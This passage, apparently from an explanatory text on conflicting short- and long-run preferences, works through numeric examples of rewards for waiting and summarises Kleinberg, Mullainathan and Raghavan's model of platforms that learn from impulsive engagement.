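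A bonus of 27 units for waiting is acceptable under all four views, if someone else pays for it. At the moment of choice, the bonus raises the value of waiting from 33.3 to 60.3, which is more than the 60 for not waiting, so the person waits. Further ahead of the choice, they prefer waiting by an even wider margin. The views differ on cheaper help, such as removing the 60, which leaves the person worse off at the moment of choice by their own weights.

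The views also agree if the rewards turn out to be 35 and 25, because the person then prefers the sooner reward at every distance. An assistant that hasn't distinguished the two cases may therefore be responding to a conflict that doesn't exist. On the long-run view, removing the sooner reward gains 40 units if the conflict is real and loses 10 if it isn't, so removal is worthwhile if the chance of a real conflict is above 20%. On the other views, a probability of conflict isn't enough to justify removing the reward without the person's agreement.

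### Learning from impulsive use

Online platforms face this problem on a large scale, because their operators learn what people want mostly from what they click and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose operators want to benefit users but can observe only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which may keep them scrolling, and a deliberate side, which decides whether using the platform is worthwhile at all.

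A small example based loosely on their model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a user visits to read one message worth 10 units. After each item, there is a chance p that impulse makes them read another, which takes 1 unit of time and brings no benefit. On average they read p/(1 − p) extra items.

| Chance of reading on | Items per visit | Value of a visit to the user | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|---|
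| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | Moderate use |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | Heavy use |
| 0.95 | 20, if they visit | −9 | No use, because the user quits |

As the platform makes its content harder to put down, usage doubles while the benefit to the user falls by five sixths. One more step makes the user quit the platform altogether. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found this pattern in their model, where engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit. The platform makes this mistake without bad intentions, because it treats every item someone reads as an item they wanted.

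This is a serious objection to an assistant relying only on choices made at the time, even for someone who thinks those choices deserve respect. Another user might read ten items because each one is worth reading. The usage data would be the same for both users, so the platform would have to ask them, or watch what they do when it offers to end the session after the first message.
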